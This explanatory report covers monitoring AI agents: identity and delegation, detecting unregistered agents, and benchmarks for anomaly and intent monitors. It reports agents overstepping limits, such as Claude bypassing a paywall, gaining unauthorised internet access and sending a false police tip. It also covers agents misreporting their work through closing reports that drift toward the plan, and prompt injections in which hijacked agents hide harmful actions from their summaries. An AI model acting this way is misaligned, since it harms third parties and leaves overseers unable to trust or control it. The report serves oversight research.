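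In its August 2026 post, NIST, the US standards institute, also wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. It considers the basic standards for this ready inside companies, but is less optimistic about services for the public. These services have little control over the agents their customers bring and may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when the agent logs in with the customer's password. The industry group FIDO is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is still at an early stage.

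NIST's project follows the same division. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed in February to show companies how to tell agents' identities from people's, link agents to users and log what agents do. They left out of the first stage external agents from untrusted sources, which is presumably how Amazon would describe Comet. They also asked the public how an agent could record its intent, as well as its actions, in a tamper-proof form. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session on what NIST should do next.

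### How much of this is in use

Companies can already buy products that register agents and give them identities. South names products from Microsoft and Okta, and warns that different vendors' systems don't work together well. Oswal and Cadeddu have built a system that checks each action before it happens and keeps a signed record. They report that four of its five parts are running in private pilots, but they don't yet have results to show whether it works in practice.

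The credentials agents use suggest that delegation is still rare. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide those tools. Of these servers, 88% need a credential, 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. RFC 8693 is part of OAuth, so at most 8.5% of the servers could have used its tokens, and many of those probably used ordinary tokens with no actor in them. Delegation may be more common on companies' private servers. But with a fixed key, the service receiving the request cannot identify the caller as an agent unless somebody created a separate key for the agent and labelled it.

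### Finding agents that nobody registered

Delegation also depends on employees telling the company about their agents, and many don't. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that security teams know of about a third of the AI software in their organisations. The vendor sells tools for finding the rest, so it may overstate how much security teams miss, but even if they missed much less, some agents would still appear in a company's logs as people.

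Canale and Soulis tried to find such agents on the employee's computer instead of in the service's log. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands between messages, so a simple detector could flag any program that has an encrypted internet connection and has started a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands.

They argue that this can't work alone, because an agent can have a "behavioural twin". This is the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. They describe each program p by two sets of features,

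x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

where β is its behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι is identity, such as the name of the software and of the service it connects to. If an agent a and an ordinary program b are twins, β(a) = β(b). Any detector f that uses only behaviour must then give f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the ordinary program.

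Their own program, Agent Detector, adds identity by checking which program on a Windows computer holds each connection and trying to match the remote address to a list of known AI services. It uses address ranges that some AI companies publish and the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up internet names. It also checks whether the program runs commands, which AI tools are installed and how they are configured. It doesn't read prompts or files, and it informs the employee instead of blocking the agent.

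Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one laptop with twelve artificial agents and nine harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs were twins that connected to services such as a public library of Python software. Five did ordinary programming jobs, and the last reproduced a situation that an earlier version of the detector had misclassified. They ran everything five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector flagged it in most runs.

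| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known AI program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation, for a false alarm rate of 44%. Agent Detector raised no false alarms. With administrator rights, it caught eleven of the twelve agents and missed one that connected only occasionally.

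These results overstate how well Agent Detector works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same tests, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started, when the evidence was fresh. They also tested only nine harmless programs. Even if those were a random sample, zero false alarms in nine would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about a third.

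The detector performed worse in follow-up tests under less favourable conditions. Canale and Soulis scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected intermittently, and the detector found it in 15 of those scans. When an agent kept one connection open to a service that shared its addresses with other websites, the detector could identify the service for at most five minutes, until the computer discarded its record of the service's name, and in normal use the detector scans only once an hour. The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

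Canale and Soulis concluded that behaviour is not enough to identify agents, whereas Wang and colleagues identified them very well by behaviour, but the two studies made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared agents with people, who move a mouse differently from software. Canale and Soulis compared agents with other software, using only simple rules about connections and commands. They accept that finer features, such as the rhythm in which a language model's answer arrives, might separate an agent from ordinary automation, but they did not test this. On a company laptop full of scripts, the name of the service that a program connects to is easier to obtain than these features, and easier to explain to an employee.

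For the 2 a.m. export, a detector like this could show the analyst that an agent was active on the employee's laptop at the time. That makes the agent a likely source, but doesn't prove it sent the request. The evidence is weaker for a browser agent, because the detector can find an installed browser such as Comet but excludes browsers' connections. Nothing it collects shows whether the employee or the agent clicked the export button.

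### The 2 a.m. export with better logs

If the company adopted the best of these measures, the employee's agent would have its own identity and a delegated token, and every token would work only with a key held in secure hardware. The customer database would record the names of both the employee and the agent, along with the result of the key check.

| What happened | Account | Actor | Key check |
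|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee exported the list | Employee | None | Passed |
| 2. A thief used a stolen token | Employee | None, or the agent if the token was the agent's | Failed |
| 3. The agent exported it as asked | Employee | Agent | Passed |
| 4. The agent followed a prompt injection | Employee | Agent | Passed |
| 5. The agent misjudged its task | Employee | Agent | Passed |

The thief's attempt now stands out in the log, and the key check stops it before the list is exported. A thief who controls the employee's laptop could still get requests signed there. The log also distinguishes the employee's own export from the agent's, as long as the employee hasn't given the agent a password as well. But cases 3, 4 and 5 still look alike, since the same agent makes the same permitted request in all three.

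## Judging whether an agent's action was wanted

For someone overseeing an agent, comprehension mostly means telling apart three cases that look the same even in better logs: the employee asked the sales agent for the 2 a.m. export, a stranger's email prompted it, or the agent misjudged its task.

### From identity to intent

Takeover detection is meant to identify who is acting because that usually settles whether the action was wanted. People rarely harm their own accounts, and most of what a thief does is against the owner's wishes. A service that detects a stranger in an account can lock it without working out what the stranger is trying to do.

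This shortcut fails for agents. The employee gave the sales agent its access, so knowing that the agent acted doesn't show whether the export was wanted. Checking permissions doesn't help either, since the agent's token allows exports in all three cases. The cases differ only in how the export relates to what the employee asked for. The overseer therefore has to ask whether the employee requested the export or would have accepted it as part of the job.

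The second half of that question matters because people rarely list every step of a task they hand over. An employee who asks for a sales report expects the agent to open the sales database without being told to. An overseer who treated every unmentioned step as unwanted would object to nearly everything the agent did.

Judging one step at a time can also miss harm. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that harm can come from a combination of actions that are each authorised. For example, the sales agent is allowed to read the customer list and send email, but the company would object if the agent emailed the list to a competitor.

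Identity still matters when a thief steals an agent's token, as happened with Drift. It also matters in a prompt injection, where the overseer has to find out who wrote the instruction the agent followed, because the sender of an email has no authority over the employee's agent.

### What the overseer can compare

The evidence is the principal's request, the material the agent read, and the agent's tool calls in order. A tool call is a single use of a piece of software, such as a database query or an outgoing email. For the 2 a.m. export, these records might contain the following.

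| Evidence | Case 3: the employee asked for it | Case 4: prompt injection | Case 5: the agent's misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Export the customer list before the morning meeting | Sort the inbox and draft replies | Help prepare for the morning's sales meeting |
| Material read | The calendar | An email telling AI assistants to export the list | The calendar and last quarter's report |
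| Tool calls | Read calendar, export list, save file | Read inbox, export list, send file to an outside address | Read calendar, read report, export list, save file |

In case 4, the request doesn't concern customer data, and the export comes straight after the agent opened the email. The order is important evidence because an email opened after the export could not have caused it. In case 5, neither the request nor the material the agent read mentions an export, so the idea was the agent's own. The export might still have been wanted, since some employees would be pleased to find the list ready, but others would be alarmed that a copy existed.

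An overseer often can't get all of this. The customer database logs the export, but only the agent's own software holds the request and the text of the email. If employees bring their own agents, the company may have only the tool calls.

### Learning an agent's usual sequences

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, designed a detector for this situation. It needs only the log of a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It uses each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning, which Liu and colleagues note are often confidential.

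The main example in TraceAegis is an agent that directs patients to the right hospital department. The agent looks up a list of symptom keywords, sends the patient's symptoms to a tool that recommends departments, and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department.

1. It takes a set of normal runs and gives each tool a level according to how early the agent uses it. The keyword list is at level 1, the recommendation tool at level 2 and the departments at level 3. Tools that the agent uses in either order, such as orthopaedics and psychiatry, share a level.
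2. It splits each run into chains with one tool from each level. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces one chain ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry. An unusual pair of departments is therefore not suspicious in itself.
3. A language model turns each chain into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. The language model merges the rules for chains that use the same tools, giving "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
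5. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags it if any chain is unfamiliar. If all the chains are familiar, a language model checks whether the details fit the rules. A run that sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check.

For a run P, the test is

Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P)

Struc(P) is true if the sequence of tools is familiar, Sem(P) is true if the details fit, and ∧ means both must hold.

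Liu and colleagues built test datasets for the hospital agent and for one that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each dataset had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, which came from improper requests or from malicious instructions in a tool's output. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as psychiatry for back pain. The table compares TraceAegis, using the language model DeepSeek-V3, with DeepSeek-V3 alone.

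| Abnormal runs | Caught by the model alone, of 150 | Caught by TraceAegis, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, unfamiliar sequence | 120 | 141 |
| Hospital, familiar sequence | 113 | 148 |
| Purchasing, unfamiliar sequence | 143 | 150 |
| Purchasing, familiar sequence | 84 | 130 |

An F1 score combines the share of abnormal runs caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and is 1 when both are 100%. TraceAegis's best scores were 0.965 for the hospital and 0.936 for purchasing. The levels contributed most to these scores. Without them, the hospital score with DeepSeek-V3 dropped to 0.756 because the rules for different departments were mixed together.

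Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that searches software for security flaws. The company's testers attacked the agent, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of their 140 altered sequences. In one attack, a file in a public code repository caused the agent to write its report before running the check that should have come first. Liu and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for this trial.

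False alarms are also the weak point in the main test. Judging from the published figures, TraceAegis wrongly flagged between 3% and 8% of normal runs with either of the two best language models. The figures are also consistent with half the test runs being abnormal, a far higher share than in ordinary use. If one run in 10,000 were abnormal, only about three in every thousand alerts would be real, even at the lowest of these false alarm rates.

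A bigger limitation for the overseer is that TraceAegis does not take the principal's request as input. The hospital agent passes the patient's symptoms to a tool, so the gateway records them anyway. But the sales agent has no reason to mention in its calls to the customer database that the employee wants help with a meeting. If its tool calls in cases 3 and 5 were the same, TraceAegis would have to give both cases the same verdict.

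Both test agents also do one narrow job in a fairly fixed order. If the sales agent has never exported anything before, TraceAegis would flag the export in all three cases, including the one the employee wanted. If the agent exports the list every month, TraceAegis would allow the export in all three, though it might flag sending the file to an outside address. A gateway also has no record of commands that an agent runs directly on the employee's laptop or buttons it clicks in a browser.

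### Monitors that read the request

Another approach is to give a second language model the request and the record of the work, and have it flag decisions the principal should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark for such monitors in October. They use Endsley's three levels to explain why it is needed, arguing that someone who delegates a long task has to notice what happened, understand it and anticipate what may follow.

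The benchmark, AgentMonBench, covers software engineering and has three parts with 100 examples each. In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor has to find important program behavior that the description no longer specifies. In SilentSwap, they made five changes to a program that contradict its description but pass its existing tests. For example, the changed program might mark an answer correct if it means roughly the same as the reference answer, when the description requires an exact match.

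FeedbackTrace comes closest to an overseer's job. It uses real sessions in which a person objected to a coding agent's decision. The monitor gets only the record from before the objection and has to identify that decision. In one example, the agent's clean-up of a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight language models. Each worked once from the raw records and once from records that a separate program had grouped by activity, so that the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply appeared together. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 1.

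| Part | What the score measures | Raw records | Sorted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding behaviour that nobody specified | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining how the program's behaviour changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Even the best monitor scored only about half the available marks on FeedbackTrace. The monitors' instructions also stated that every session contained a decision worth raising, which a real overseer can't assume.

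A separate test measured whether three of the models could distinguish sessions that warranted an alert from sessions that didn't, using 50 of each. With raw records, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 90% of the sessions that warranted one and 88% of those that didn't, so its alerts barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 did best, but even with sorted records it caught only 54% of the real cases and raised false alarms in 16% of the others.

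Sun and colleagues checked three monitors' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that the relevant events were in the monitor's input every time. In the other two parts, the evidence was present in roughly 70% to 80% of failures. If a person had made these mistakes, Endsley's taxonomy would class most of them as errors of comprehension, which more complete logs would not have prevented. The monitors did do worse with longer records, however. When given raw records, the three cited the right piece of evidence in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest.

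FeedbackTrace has the same limitation as the incident reports from aviation and medicine. Its correct answers come from complaints, so it covers only decisions that users noticed and minded. A monitor would be most useful for decisions that nobody noticed, and the benchmark can't measure how well a monitor would judge those.

### Hijacked agents and their summaries

A busy principal may read only the agent's closing summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested how far an attacker could exploit this by hijacking an agent. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 language models, and 8,648 succeeded.

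In one scenario, a user asks a hijacked assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user gets a tidy list of emails and has no reason to look further.

Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its final answer also met the organisers' criteria for concealment. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but their final answers met the criteria in 24% to 46% of those cases, so a final answer that reports no problem is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

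These rates don't measure how often agents get hijacked in ordinary use. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this type. The models date from 2025, and at least one successor resists attacks better. When the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

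An agent's tool calls are harder to disguise than its summary. In the email scenario, the log would show the assistant marking a message as read, which the user had not asked for, but a person or program would have to compare the log with the user's request to notice.

### Ten unwanted calls in a hundred thousand

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are unwanted. A detector catches 90% of the unwanted calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real, because unwanted calls, like takeovers, are rare. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 25 hours of work each day, or about three full shifts.

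Three minutes per alert is optimistic. An analyst can check a login's address and device quickly, but to judge an agent's action they may have to read the request, several documents and dozens of earlier calls. At ten minutes each, the same review would take 85 hours.

Reviewing whole tasks instead of single calls reduces the number of reviews only slightly if false alarms occur at random. If the 100,000 calls belong to 5,000 tasks of 20 calls each, about 9.5% of harmless tasks will contain at least one false alarm, which leaves about 475 tasks to review. The reduction is large only if single tasks that are unusual but legitimate set off many of the false alarms.

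The company could instead check only the kinds of call that can do serious damage, such as exports, payments and deletions. If there are 2,000 of these a day and they include all 10 unwanted calls, the detector raises about 10 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones, and the review takes an hour. But somebody has to guess in advance which kinds of call to check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search on a much larger scale. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of Claude's work for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review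 found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Reading the flagged transcripts at three minutes each would have taken one person 460,000 hours, or roughly 230 years of full-time work. A language model was the only practical choice, but the result therefore depends on how well Claude detects misconduct by Claude. It also depends on searching the right records. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set where internet access turned out to be available. One transcript in that set contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August.

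### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

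On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the website contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

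This is a real example of case 5. Submitting the form was arguably part of the task and broke no explicit rule about forms, but nobody at Anthropic wanted a false murder tip. A detector that only compared Claude's actions with the list of prohibitions could easily have missed it.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter, which had nothing to do with agents, had kept it from investigators. The police had the tip all along but had no reason to think that software had written it. Anthropic could tell what had written it, but evidently did not recognise the problem for weeks.

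Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In an incident that became public later in October, Claude was working on an internal statistics project and fetched vote counts from a Georgia state website that normally charges for them. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude did this by requesting an access token. The goal was legitimate and only the method was unwanted, so a monitor that checked only the result against the request would have found nothing wrong.

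Neither incident involved a delegated credential. The police form was open to the public, and Claude was under instructions not to log in anywhere. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), the Georgia token came from an old version of the website, which issued tokens to visitors. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that Claude also reused access tokens in some tests. This reuse was probably among the workarounds, which would mean that nobody had given Claude the tokens for that purpose.

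The incidents are therefore good evidence that agents misjudge their tasks and that overseers can be slow to notice, but none of them involved an agent misusing access that a person had lent it. With a delegated credential, the harm could be greater, because the agent could reach the person's private data and its request would carry their name.

### Where the methods of takeover detection break down

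Takeover detection depends on the account's owner having fairly stable habits. A purchasing agent's tool calls are similarly stable, but a general assistant may book flights one day and rewrite a spreadsheet the next, so its calls vary with the task. An overseer could learn what is normal for each type of task, but would need the request to know which task the agent was doing. A new version of the language model may also do the same job through different calls, so the pattern can change suddenly even when the principal has done nothing new.

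It also needs the impostor's actions to leave a different record from the owner's. The organisers of the injection competition chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's assigned work. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug might insert a backdoor instead. Both tasks involve editing code, so a log of tool names would look the same for each. If the log included the content of the edits, a reader who understood the code could see the difference. For cases 3 and 5 of the export, even a complete log of the tool calls may not help, because the difference is in what the employee wanted.

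When the records don't show whether an account was taken over, the service can ask the owner. An agent's principal can answer a similar question only if they know what the agent did. An employee who is asked "Did your agent do anything wrong last night?" may have little information besides the agent's summary, which a prompt injection may have shaped. A specific question works better, such as "Your agent exported the customer list at 2 a.m. and sent it to this address. Did you want that?" The employee can answer this without having known about the export, but someone must first have found the export in the log.

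Asking also takes up the principals' time. If the 100,000 daily calls come from the agents of 500 employees, the 509 alerts mean about one question per employee per day, and 98% of the questions will be about something harmless. An employee who has answered yes fifty times in a row may well answer yes again without reading the question.

Sometimes the principal hasn't yet decided what they want. Sun and colleagues had a coding agent choose the best settings for a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. With one setting, the classifier labeled 70% of items correctly and found every target item. With another, it labeled 80% correctly but found only a third of the target items. The plan gave neither measure priority. Working alone, the agent chose the second setting and explained its assumption afterwards. When the researchers added a review step before the choice, the agent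 asked the user, who also preferred the second setting. The agent had guessed correctly when working alone, but no monitor could have confirmed that from the records, which didn't include the user's preference.

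## Predicting what an agent will do next

The sales agent has just exported the customer list at 2 a.m., and the overseer wants to know where the file will go. Endsley's model calls this kind of prediction projection. Software can use the agent's tools and permissions to work out what the agent could do next, but people and software can only estimate what it will do.

### Reach and behaviour

An agent's reach is everything its tools and permissions let it do, and the permission graphs that trace an intruder's reach can also trace an agent's. Suppose the sales agent can read the calendar, read the inbox, export customer records, save files, delete files and send email. It could then save the exported records to a folder or email them to anyone. It could not change anyone's salary, because none of its six tools gives it access to the payroll system.

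The reach computed from the list of tools is a minimum, because an agent that can run commands can write new tools for itself. It can also find unlisted routes. Claude got Georgia's vote counts with a token from an old version of the state's website, a route that presumably nobody at Anthropic had listed.

With six tools, the agent can make 6⁵ = 7,776 different sequences of five calls, even before counting the choice of files and addresses. Its permissions allow all of them, so they don't show which are likely. The likely sequences depend on the language model, the employee's request and whatever the agent reads as it works, which could include an email that arrives at 2:01. The overseer has to estimate them from how agents have behaved before.

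Such estimates are rough because agents don't behave the same way every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had agents built on 15 models attempt each task five times. They turned off the random element in the models' choice of words wherever the model allowed it. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

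consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Order can matter a great deal. Deleting old records is routine once they are backed up, but an agent that deletes them first may lose them permanently.

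*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for a strong agent that operates a computer through its screen. In ten attempts per task, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On roughly four tasks in ten, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so one success did not guarantee another.

An overseer could also ask a language model for a forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate whether agents built on the same model had completed 100 coding tasks.

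| Model | Average estimate after reviewing the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Estimates made partway through a task were little better. Two of the models usually became less confident as the work went on, but their confidence fell about as much whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models released up to mid-2026, found that newer models' confidence matches their average success rate better, but on one of their two benchmarks newer models were no better at telling which of their own attempts had failed. All these estimates predict only whether the agent will succeed at its task, and an agent can succeed at preparing a sales meeting and still make an unwanted export.

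### Forecasting from past runs

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that forecasts harm directly. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent that reads sensitive customer records is at the mild level. If it then sends an email, it moves to violated, because sending an email is irreversible.

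Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved between levels in 285 recorded runs. From the mild level, an agent had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to violated. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

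0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Within five steps, the figure averages 46%, but it varies widely by type of task. It was 85% in communication tasks and below 5% from every level in system administration and debugging.

In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. Task type alone could account for most of this accuracy. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

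The monitor also can't read what is in an email. If the sales agent removed the customers' personal details before sending a summary to the team, the monitor would still count a violation. It forecasts that an agent will send something out after reading sensitive data, but sending it may be what the employee wanted.

### Plans as predictors

Many agents state a plan before they start, which seems a much more direct guide to what they will do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, in the summer of 2025. The developers relied heavily on an agent's plan when they reviewed its work, and treated the plan as a faithful account of how the agent had worked. The paper cites five participants for this finding. One had moved to writing detailed specifications and task lists that the model could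 "blindly follow". The developers rarely watched their agents at work, so they had few chances to see one depart from its plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how often agents do so. They used records of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects, containing 355,942 tool calls. They compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its closing report, after sorting the steps in each into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Their measure of departure from the plan is

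divergence = 1 − (planned steps that the log matches in order) / (all planned steps)

Suppose the sales agent plans to read the calendar, read last quarter's report and write a briefing. If it skips the report, the log matches two of the three steps and the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The average divergence was 0.357 across the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps.

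The measure is coarse because it ignores extra steps. If the sales agent carries out its whole plan and also exports the customer list, the divergence is 0. The typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions, and a log that long will match many short plans by chance. Agents may therefore have strayed further than the measured divergence. Another error inflates the divergence. A language model extracted the plans from the agents' text, and in a check by hand, about a fifth of the steps it listed weren't in the text.

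Developers were just as likely to change the agent's code later whether or not the agent had kept to its plan. An overseer who treated every departure from the plan as a warning would get many warnings, and in these sessions they would not have helped predict which work needed correcting.

The closing reports were a poor guide to what had changed, covering on average only 9.4% of the agent's actions. When an agent had kept to its plan, its report typically resembled the log more than the plan, but the further it had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). A developer who compares only the plan and the report can easily miss the sessions in which the agent departed from the plan. All the sessions involved coding, so office agents may behave differently.

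### Endsley's model for teams

Endsley and others extended situation awareness to teams. To work together, team members need compatible perception, comprehension and projection, which they achieve through shared mental models. These models improve as members compare what they expected with what happened. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents undermine this process by introducing three kinds of uncertainty.

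| Kind | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Which steps the agent will take during a task | Halfway through preparing for a meeting, the agent decides to export the customer list |
| Epistemic | Whether what it produces is true, well founded and suitable | Its summary states that it used only last quarter's report |
| Regime | Whether the same aims, limits and abilities will govern it next time | The provider updates the model overnight, and the new version exports lists routinely |

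Lou and colleagues think the three levels still describe what a person needs to know, although the content of each level changes. Perception includes noticing when an agent changes course, which may appear only as a small revision to its plan. Comprehension includes understanding how the agent has divided up the task and whether those parts still serve the goal. Projection includes predicting how the agent will weigh competing aims, such as thoroughness and confidentiality. They call it "projection congruence" when the person and the agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to those aims.

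In their view, the team model fits less well with what happens over time. It assumes that working together builds justified trust, but a person and an agent can agree on the state of a task and still differ on what the agent may do without asking. Fluent answers can also build trust that collapses at the first obvious error.

The model also assumes that people learn from corrections. An agent may revise its approach faster than a person can follow, and its early steps can limit the later ones, so that a small misunderstanding grows. The person's feedback is a response to the agent's earlier output, so the person and the agent can reinforce each other's mistakes. A correction can also go out of date, which Lou and colleagues call "corrective obsolescence". If the employee teaches the agent to ask before exporting anything and an update changes how the agent weighs such instructions, the employee's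 expectation that it will ask is out of date.

Shared awareness doesn't guarantee control either. Suppose the employee has approved the sales agent's briefings for twenty mornings. Both know about the same meeting, report and next task, so their awareness appears to match. But the employee can't see that the agent has begun to favour thoroughness over confidentiality. Lou and colleagues call this "oversight decoupling", where the overseer sees sensible results and still has the formal authority to stop the agent, but no longer knows how it makes its choices. They recommend requiring new permission before an agent goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to other systems.

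The paper is a conceptual commentary with no data of its own, and it poses many of its points as research questions. The inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured supports the claim about trajectories, and the thin closing reports support the claim about what agents produce. The claims about trust and learning are much less well supported. To test them, researchers would have to follow the same people and agents for weeks and measure whether the people's predictions got better or worse.

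### People are unpredictable too

Human teammates also change their plans and priorities and write flattering reports, but Lou and colleagues answer that shared norms and accountability constrain them. For example, an employee who exports the customer list at night knows that somebody may ask about it. This is a reasonable answer for teammates, but it doesn't cover intruders, who don't care about the company's norms and are at least as hard to predict.

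When an intruder takes over an account, the company can lock it without predicting what the intruder will do next. But most of what an AI agent does is wanted, and a company that stopped its agents whenever they could do harm would be stopping them constantly. It therefore needs to know which of the possible actions an agent is likely to take.

Agents are easier to predict than colleagues or intruders in one way, because a company can run them through a task repeatedly beforehand. It could give the sales agent the same task 300 times on a test copy of its systems. If the agent never made an unwanted export, the true rate would probably be below 1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after n runs without an event is about 3/n. A 1% rate would still mean five unwanted exports a day if 500 employees' agents each did the task daily. The result would also apply only to that version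 of the agent and that kind of input, and an attacker would choose emails that the testers hadn't thought of.

### Ninety seconds to review, two seconds to act

A correct prediction is useful only if it comes early enough. The security writer Winn Schwartau illustrates this with a jewellery shop. The alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so a window that holds for longer than that protects the jewels. For an agent, the condition is

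time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Suppose an agent makes a call every two seconds, and a reviewer needs 90 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and stop the agent. The agent makes 45 more calls in that time.

| When the alert comes | Time to harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the harmful call | None | 90 seconds late |
| At the export, one call before the agent emails the file | 2 seconds | 88 seconds late |
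| 3.7 calls ahead, the average warning in SafetyDrift | 7.4 seconds | About 83 seconds late |
| 50 calls ahead | 100 seconds | 10 seconds to spare |

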